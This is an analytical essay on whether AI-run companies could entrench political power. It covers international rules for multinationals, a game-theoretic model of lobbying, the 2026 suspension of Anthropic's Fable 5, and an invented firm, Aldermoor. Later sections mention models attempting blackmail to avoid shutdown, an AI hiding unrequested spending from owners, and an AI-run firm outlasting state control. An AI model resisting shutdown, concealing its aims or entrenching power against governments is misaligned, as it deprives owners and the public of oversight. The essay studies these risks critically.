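No international body can charter, tax or dissolve a company, so each country regulates the part of a multinational within its jurisdiction. In the 1970s governments began negotiating a United Nations code of conduct for multinationals. *Looking Back, Looking Ahead* (2016), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, describes this as the first international attempt at comprehensive rules on the rights and duties of both governments and companies.

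One definition in the United Nations' draft code (1983) would have applied well to AI-controlled firms. It covered linked entities in two or more countries, whatever their legal form, if a common system of decision-making allowed them to follow one strategy. The definition did not depend on who or what made the decisions. But it was in square brackets, which meant that diplomats had not agreed on it. The United Nations' *Report by the President of the forty-sixth session of the General Assembly* (1992) records that delegations thought consensus on the code was impossible. By then many countries that had wanted to restrain multinationals were competing for their investment.

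The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises have lasted since 1976, partly because they are less demanding. The OECD (2023) describes them as recommendations from governments to companies on matters such as human rights, bribery and the environment. Fifty-one governments had signed up when the OECD updated the Guidelines in June 2023, according to Germany's economy ministry (BMWK, 2023). Each must set up a National Contact Point, an office that hears complaints and offers mediation. The office can publish a finding against a company but can't fine the company or order it to pay a victim. Marian Ingrams objects in *The 2023 update of the OECD Guidelines sets stronger standards for companies* that the update raised the standards for companies but required little more of governments, so enforcement still depends on how seriously each government takes it.

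In 2011 the UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under the principles, states must protect people from abuses by companies, companies should respect human rights wherever they operate, and victims need access to a remedy. To meet this standard, a company should carry out due diligence, which means looking for harm in its operations and supply chain and dealing with what it finds. The principles created no new legal duties, though several countries have since written parts of them into law.

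In 2024 the European Union adopted a directive that made due diligence compulsory for large companies, then cut it back before it took effect. *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) raised the thresholds for European companies from 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. It also removed the duty to adopt a climate plan, dropped the EU-wide rules on liability to victims and limited fines to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. In *Updated Datahub shows 1,400 corporate groups covered by weakened CSDDD*, SOMO, a Dutch research group that campaigns for stricter rules, counts 974 European groups still covered, 71 per cent fewer than under the 2024 version. Companies must comply from July 2029.

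The employee threshold creates an odd gap for AI-run firms because legislators used the number of employees to measure a company's size, which works poorly when software does the work. The European Commission says that a European company must exceed both the employee and turnover thresholds, while a foreign company needs only €1.5 billion of turnover within the EU. A French company with €50 billion in turnover and 200 employees would normally escape the directive, although some franchising and licensing businesses come under separate thresholds. A Delaware company with the same staff and sales would be covered.

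These instruments deal with harm to people and the environment much more than with political power. The OECD Guidelines do ask companies to avoid improper involvement in local politics, but lawful lobbying does not count as improper. None of the instruments would let a country break up a firm that had become too powerful. The global minimum tax gives governments more power over multinationals because countries write it into their own tax law, though American opposition has weakened it.

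### Which checks would still bind an AI-run firm

An AI-run firm would still need states to protect its property. If courts refused to enforce its contracts and banks froze its accounts, better software wouldn't recover the money. It would also need electricity and chips, and Singh and Reuel suggest that governments could restrict both. They cite a forecast that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, more than twice as much as in the mid-2020s. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much power. But a firm that rents computing in ten countries could move its work if one cut it off, so these restrictions work best when imposed by the few countries that control the supply of chips, or by several countries acting together.

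The East India Company remained subject to the British state even though it had its own army, and no AI company has one. A state's power over such a company would weaken if it replaced its soldiers with autonomous weapons that only the company that made them could operate. The government might then depend on that company for its defence, much as Ukraine depended on Starlink, and could hardly use the weapons to enforce a court order against it.

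Employees, as well as laws, helped limit the power of these firms. The rebellion that ended the East India Company's rule began among its own soldiers. Mexico nationalised its oil after foreign companies refused to pay a wage award that followed a strike. Some of the evidence in the journalist Ida Tarbell's investigation of Standard Oil came from an office boy whose job was to burn company records. He noticed the name of his Sunday school teacher, a rival refiner, in the papers and gave them to the teacher. An AI-run firm would have no soldiers to rebel and few workers to strike or leak. Its suppliers' staff could still refuse to serve it, but they would know much less about what it was doing than its own employees would.

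Public pressure would also have fewer targets. When Musk joined the government, protesters urged people to sell their Teslas. By early April 2025 Tesla's shares had fallen by nearly half from their December peak, and Atal and colleagues note that JPMorgan analysts blamed his political role. The protests worked as well as they did because Musk was famous and sold cars to the public. A firm that sold software to other companies and had no well-known owner would be much harder to boycott.

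The obsolescing bargain depends on assets that can't move. If a country seized an AI-run firm's local data centre, it would get the buildings and chips, but the firm could carry on using a copy of its model kept abroad. Its mines, ports and power stations would still be as vulnerable to seizure as oil wells. The firm might therefore rent as much as it could, but it would then depend on the owners.

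Delay sometimes weakened control over firms. In the eighteenth century a letter from London to Bengal took about six months, so the East India Company's officials in India could start a war before anybody in London knew of it. Delay helped the authorities against Standard Oil, however, because the company took seven years to settle into its New Jersey structure after the Ohio ruling. The federal case lasted five years, and an AI-run firm might reorganise many times during such a case. A court can deal with this by forbidding the firm to move assets or change its structure until the case ends, but it must do so before the firm acts.

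Firms also change when their leaders retire, die or lose control to somebody else. An outside investor bought control of United Fruit in the late 1960s, and its board could not prevent it. Nobody could buy control of a company with no owners and no shares for sale. An AI manager would not grow old, although its operators might replace it with a newer model every year. If nobody had the authority to replace it, the firm could keep following its original instructions long after its founder died, and only a court or a legislature could change them.

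## Does influence lead to entrenched power?

An AI-run firm would have no soldiers who could rebel and few office staff who could leak its documents, but this would matter only if the firm first became powerful enough for someone to want it removed. The argument that it could become that powerful has five premises.

1. AI makes influence cheaper.
2. One firm gains more from this than its opponents do.
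3. Influence produces rules that favour the firm.
4. Those rules increase the firm's resources, so it can buy more influence.
5. Courts, regulators, voters and rivals fail to keep pace.

The argument concludes that the firm becomes entrenched. If each of the five premises had an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 17 per cent. The premises probably aren't independent. If the firm had much better AI than everybody else, several of them would become more likely at once, and 17 per cent would be too low. Even if all five premises are true, the firm may not become entrenched. Its influence could grow for years and then level off, leaving it rich and well connected but unable to resist a government determined to break it up.

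### Cheaper influence

A firm can now have a model read every American state bill for about $16,000 a year, so AI makes some of the work cheaper. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar expects AI to create a much faster feedback loop between money and getting things done more generally. She points out that a billionaire who wants a larger staff has to find people with the right skills, persuade them to do the work and manage them, and that organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. With AI, the billionaire can buy more computing power and run more copies of a model.

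Access to officials does not get cheaper in the same way, because they have no more time for meetings than before. Many decisions don't depend on a meeting, though. The premise is fairly safe for monitoring, drafting and applications, but much less safe for access.

### A contest over one rule

The economist Gordon Tullock published a simple model in 1980 that helps with the claim that one firm gains more than its opponents. Two sides fight over a rule worth *V* to whichever wins. The firm buys an amount of effort *x* at a cost of *c* per unit, and its opponent buys *y* at a cost of *d*. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, so the firm's expected gain is

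*V* · *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *c* · *x*

Each side adds effort until spending another dollar on it would raise expected winnings by a dollar. For the firm this means *V* · *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = *c*, and for the opponent *V* · *x*/(*x* + *y*)² = *d*. Dividing the second equation by the first gives *x*/*y* = *d*/*c*, so the firm's chance of winning is *d*/(*c* + *d*).

If both costs are 1, each side has a 50 per cent chance. If AI cuts both to 0.1, the chance is still 50 per cent. If AI cuts only the firm's cost to 0.1, the firm's chance rises to 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent.

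Suppose the rule is worth $10 million. If both sides have AI, or neither does, each spends $2.5 million. When both have it, that money buys ten times as much effort, and officials get ten times as much to read. If only the firm has it, each side spends only about $830,000, because the opponent has little hope of winning and the firm needs less to beat it. Low spending on lobbying is therefore not good evidence that a firm has little influence.

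The 91 per cent figure assumes that AI cuts all the firm's costs tenfold. If AI cuts only the costs of drafting and monitoring tenfold, and these make up 40 per cent of the cost of each unit of effort, the firm's cost per unit falls from 1 to 0.64 and its chance of winning rises to 61 per cent. If all the firm's costs fall tenfold but the opponent's also fall fivefold, the firm's chance is 67 per cent.

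The model also assumes that effort decides the outcome. A more general version uses the square root of each side's effort, for instance because legislators have firm views of their own. A firm with a tenfold advantage then has a 76 per cent chance of winning. The richer side in Washington does not win much more often than the poorer one, which suggests that effort matters less than the basic model assumes.

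### Opponents who don't organise

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why large groups often do little to defend their shared interests. Every member benefits when the group wins, including those who did nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Small groups have less trouble, partly because members notice when one of them stops contributing. Large groups often survive by selling their members a separate service, as American farm organisations did with insurance.

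Whether the losers act together can matter more than any difference in AI. Suppose a rule would earn a firm $10 million and cost 1,000 shopkeepers $10,000 each. If the shopkeepers acted together, they would have as much at stake as the firm and an equal chance of winning. If each considers only her own loss, the whole group will fight no harder than one person with $10,000 at stake, because once somebody has done that much, nobody else gains by adding to it. The firm then wins 99.9 per cent of the time in Tullock's model. Cutting everybody's lobbying costs tenfold doesn't change these odds.

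AI might still help the shopkeepers. A detailed legal objection that costs $30,000 isn't worth writing for a shopkeeper who stands to lose $10,000. If AI cut the price to $300, one shopkeeper could send it alone, and a single good objection can be enough to make an agency respond. AI could also find the other 999 shopkeepers, show each what the rule would cost her, and collect pledges that fall due only if enough people join. 80,000 Hours lists AI tools that help people reason and coordinate as one of the promising ways to resist concentrated power.

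But crowdfunding sites have offered conditional pledges for years without solving Olson's problem. A firm can also use the same tools to invent supporters, which makes officials more suspicious of real ones. AI seems more likely to help a scattered group that already has an association, such as a trade body with three employees, than one that has never organised.

### Would one firm have the best AI?

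One firm could have much lower costs than its opponents if it controlled the best models. Such control would be more likely if AI were a natural monopoly, an industry in which one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two could. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that machine learning has some features of a natural monopoly. Training a model is expensive, but answering each additional question costs little. The developer of a popular model also collects more data from users, which it can use to improve the model and attract more users. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* also predicted in 2023 that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly.

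Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that high training costs don't keep competitors out if the market is large enough. They compare an estimated $1 billion to train GPT-5 with more than $13 billion in expected revenue for OpenAI in 2025. They also argue that matching a leading model soon becomes cheap. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a better one for just over $5 million, though that figure excludes the research that made the model possible. By one estimate, the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months.

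Two further points support them. Performance rises slowly with computing power, so a company with a tenth as much as the leader may be only slightly behind. Developers also now improve models largely by having them practise in virtual environments that engineers build, which makes data from users less important. Goldstein and Salib say that open models, which anyone can download, consistently match the leading models of six months earlier.

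This is a good argument against lasting monopoly prices, but a six-month lead may be long enough to win a dispute over a rule. A state legislature can complete a session in that time, and the law it passes will remain in force after the lead is gone. A developer can also use a model internally before releasing it. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, where a firm might have an advantage even if everyone had the same model, because a company that can afford to run a million copies will get more done than a charity that can afford ten.

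Goldstein and Salib themselves describe a possible future in which AI companies have thin profit margins and no monopoly power, but immense power of other kinds. They would leave market power in AI alone for now, because the hope of large profits encourages innovation. They base this judgement on prices and quality, and a government worried about political influence might reach a different one. But if they are right about competition, an AI-run freight company would rent much the same models as its opponents, and its odds would stay closer to 50 per cent than to 91.

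### From influence to rules, and from rules to money

American firms that gave to the president's party got more tariff exemptions, and Nvidia got looser export controls after its chief executive argued for them. These cases support the premise that influence produces favourable rules, but most attempts to change policy fail. For example, the Senate voted 99–1 to keep state AI laws even though a well-connected industry had campaigned against them.

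A firm may not need to win such prominent fights. Suppose it faces 1,000 minor decisions a year worth $200,000 each, such as permits, product definitions and customs rulings. If AI raises its success rate from 50 to 55 per cent, it gains $10 million a year without any press coverage. The premise is more believable for these decisions than for major laws, but minor decisions are also the easiest for an official to reverse.

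Even a rule that favors a firm may not keep making it richer. New York City limited the number of its yellow taxis for decades by requiring each to carry a medallion. The early owners gained, but later ones had to buy their medallions at prices that already reflected the expected profits. By 2014 a medallion cost about $1 million. Uber and similar companies then found a way to carry passengers without medallions. The rule was still in force, but it gave medallion owners much less protection from competition, and within a few years the price had fallen below $200,000.

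A rule that keeps newcomers out helps every company already in the market, including the firm's rivals. The firm keeps most of the gain only if it is already dominant or can write the rule around something only it has.

An AI-run firm with no shareholders would pay no dividends, so it could put all its extra profit into gaining more influence. In other firms, shareholders might object to reinvesting 43 per cent of the gains, the share Kang estimates is needed to sustain lobbying. The AI-run firm's spending would still shrink once each dollar spent returned less than a dollar.

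### Whether the checks keep pace

People who expect checks on power to fail usually point to speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines a century of technological change in ten years while people think no faster, and compares this to a normal century in which everybody is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Institutions with fixed timetables would suffer most. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after Pfizer announced its trial results, possibly because the regulator had to give 15 days' public notice. Hadshar makes a similar point to Qureshi, that checks and balances developed over centuries for human speeds and abilities and may not work when small groups command vast AI workforces.

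Some institutions that check the firm's power could use AI too. AI can't shorten the time a witness needs to prepare for court, but it could let a competition authority search ten million documents in a day. Whether the authority does this will depend on its budget and on whether its staff have access to models as good as the firm's.

Entrenchment also requires a firm to keep winning. If its opponents try to remove its advantage every two years, and it has a 91 per cent chance of defeating each attempt, its chance of defeating all ten attempts over 20 years is about 39 per cent. That chance would be higher if each victory discouraged its opponents or made the firm richer, and lower if each victory angered more people. The East India Company's opponents lost many times before Parliament opened most of its trade to competitors.

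### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government took only hours to stop a leading AI developer from selling its best models. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its most capable model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards for public use. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12 it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the requirement applied even inside the United States and to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not practically tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

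The letter was an "is-informed" notice, which privately tells one company that it needs an extra export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes applying export controls to AI models and access to them as unprecedented. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that the rules were built for handing over an identifiable item, but officials applied them to a service that anyone can call at any time. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

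The government was worried about a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identified Amazon as the company that reported the technique. Kessler would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, but said the decision rested on the government's own assessment. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic, so it had reasons to want Fable to succeed. A company with worse motives might still learn from the episode that a warning to the right official can take a competitor's product off the market.

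The government lifted the controls on June 30. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks and to work with officials on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The public could use Fable again, but only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos. OpenAI had meanwhile limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

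One letter made Anthropic withdraw its best products for 18 days, even though investors had valued the company at $965 billion. This is strong evidence that states are not yet too slow to control AI companies. A firm run by Fable 5 would have lost its manager overnight, although it could have switched to another model.

But the government acted quickly because it used a procedure with no outside review, published reasons or advance hearing, so courts and legislatures did not have to act as quickly. Anthropic also complied, whereas an AI-run firm with a copy of its model in another country might resist.

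The check also depends on officials wanting to use it. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that the Defense Secretary had labelled the company a supply chain risk in March. A federal judge paused the label, but an appeals court refused to do so in a separate case. A firm on better terms with the president might never receive such a letter. 80,000 Hours warns that more government control over AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power.

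### Extreme concentration and gradual disempowerment

Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours describes three ways a few people could end up making all the important decisions. They could use AI to seize existing institutions, become rich enough to ignore them, or stop other people from understanding what is happening and organising against it. A firm that stays within the law would rely on the second and third. Hadshar's examples include AI lobbying campaigns tailored to each member of Congress, with offers of money and AI help for re-election, but the profile says it isn't yet clear how powerful such techniques will be.

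A company would have to grow enormously to entrench its power through wealth alone. If it started at 1 per cent of world output, more than any company has today, and grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent, it would take about 20 years to reach 50 per cent. 80,000 Hours says that a country or company trying to outgrow everyone else would also have to give up some gains from trade and stop its technology from spreading.

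Hadshar told Qureshi in December 2025 that if AI never improved beyond its level at that time, she wouldn't be very worried about extreme concentration of power. She would expect some companies to have a lot of influence, but within the range of historical precedent. Her concern depends on AI becoming able to do most or all human work, which would leave most people with nothing to withhold.

The most serious difficulty for her argument is that almost everybody would lose from extreme concentration of power, including most people who are powerful now, so they have good reasons to stop it. She replies that they may not recognise it in time, may be busy with a war or mass unemployment, or may accept a comfortable income in exchange for their influence. Elections could continue while party officials used biased AI systems to choose the candidates.

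In Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, people can lose power without anybody seeking it. They extend their argument about states and taxpayers to economies and cultures, which have served people partly because they needed workers, customers and audiences. Companies replace staff with AI because their competitors do, and governments allow this because they don't want to fall behind other countries. The effects then spread from one area to another. Some people still hold power at the end of Hadshar's scenario, whereas gradual disempowerment could leave nobody with any.

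*How to Count AIs* suggests that governments could tax AI-run companies and distribute the money, ban them from critical sectors, or let them grow only as they build up a record of good behaviour. Courts could also confiscate their assets. These powers would be ample if governments used them, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep wanting to. Norway offers modest hope because it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although its government still depends on workers as well as oil money.

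### Obedient AI and AI with other aims

People could use an obedient AI to make their firm powerful, or an AI could use a firm to pursue an aim that the firm's owners did not choose. These possibilities need different evidence.

Companies already seek favourable rules, so the motive is clear if the AI is obedient. What is missing is evidence that AI would give a company a lasting advantage. Researchers could look for a company that began to succeed more often with its permit applications, comments on proposed rules and lawsuits after it adopted better AI, compared with rivals of similar size and connections. If its success rate returned to normal once the rivals bought the same tools, the argument that influence leads to entrenched power would be much weaker.

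Making AI more obedient doesn't reduce this risk. Hadshar points out that large projects have always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse. Replacing those people with obedient AI removes that protection. But the people giving the orders could still lose power if they quarrel, go to prison or die.

An AI that uses a method its owner didn't expect may still be pursuing the owner's aim. The model in SocioHack found loopholes without being asked, but it was pursuing the score the researchers had set. *How to Count AIs* claims that today's AI systems already pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users, and cites experiments in which models attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. Researchers designed those scenarios to elicit such behavior, and the results don't establish that a model running a company would keep the same aim through years of updates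 and replacements.

A long trial in which an AI controlled a real budget would provide better evidence. If the AI repeatedly moved money towards something nobody had asked for, hid this from the owners and resumed after they corrected it, that would be a serious concern even if the sums were small.

Some owners might tolerate an AI that pursues its own aims. *How to Count AIs* suggests that an owner who disliked those aims could withdraw the company's assets and close it. But if the company was doing well, she might let the AI spend part of the profits on its own aims, as a kind of salary. The AI's budget would then grow with the company's profits, and the owner would have no reason to object.

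An ordinary case, with neither an ambitious owner nor a disobedient AI, seems more likely. An owner who never thinks about politics tells an AI to maximise profit, and the AI works out that lobbying is profitable. She could prevent this by limiting what the AI may spend on influence, if she thought of it.

### A fictional firm

Aldermoor is an invented company that sells software for planning lorry drivers' shifts. Below, a step is "documented" if something like it has happened, even if only in firms run by people. It is "plausible" if its parts exist but nobody is known to have combined them, and "speculative" if it depends on something nobody has observed.

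The founder forms Aldermoor, an ordinary Delaware LLC, lets an AI make its main decisions and signs whatever the AI proposes. Within three years the company has revenue of $40 million. This is plausible because the law allows the arrangement and AI agents have run small shops, but no published trial has shown one running a company of this size.

The AI reads every proposed state rule and finds that one transport agency plans to require fatigue checks in scheduling software. It submits a comment suggesting that only companies with two years of data on real shifts should qualify. There is a safety case for this, but it also favours Aldermoor, which has the data, over its newest rivals, which don't. The agency agrees. Companies run by people have often won rules that favour incumbents, so everything in this step except the AI's part has documented precedents.

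Aldermoor's first $1 million spent on influence brings in $4 million of extra profit, and the founder puts half of that into campaigns in other states. These states are harder to influence, so the $2 million returns only $2 for each dollar. She again reinvests half. By then rivals are using AI to write their own objections, and the return falls to $1.50 per dollar. If she reinvests half once more, her spending on influence will have risen from $1 million to $2 million, stayed there for a round, and then fallen to $1.5 million. Both the early growth and the later decline are plausible.

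If the founder took nothing out and returns stayed the same, spending would rise from $1 million to $4 million, $8 million and then $12 million. But the larger campaigns would probably use up the good opportunities sooner and attract more opposition. A decade of growth is speculative because Aldermoor would have to keep an advantage that its rivals can't buy.

The transport agency then loses most of its engineers to budget cuts and buys a tool from Aldermoor to check whether scheduling software meets the rule. Aldermoor now supplies the test that its own product and its rivals' products must pass. This is plausible, given that the US Department of Transportation has lost thousands of staff and plans to draft rules with a commercial model. A conflict-of-interest rule would prevent this arrangement if enforced.

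Next, the founder moves the business into two LLCs that own each other and withdraws from both. The AI keeps running the business without an owner. This is speculative, since no court appears to have decided whether the arrangement is valid, and a customer or tax authority would have good reason to challenge it.

Finally, the state tries to withdraw Aldermoor's approval. But 70 per cent of the state's lorries use Aldermoor's software, and switching would take eight months. The legislature fears empty supermarkets and abandons the attempt. Governments have backed down before when they depended on a supplier, but it is speculative that a firm with no owner could defeat a state this way.

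The state could also order Aldermoor to keep the software running while fleets moved to a competitor, or put a court-appointed manager in charge. If Aldermoor rented its model, the federal government could go to the supplier instead, much as it went to Anthropic. To survive these measures, Aldermoor would need its own model, computers beyond the government's reach, and customers willing to break the law to keep using it.
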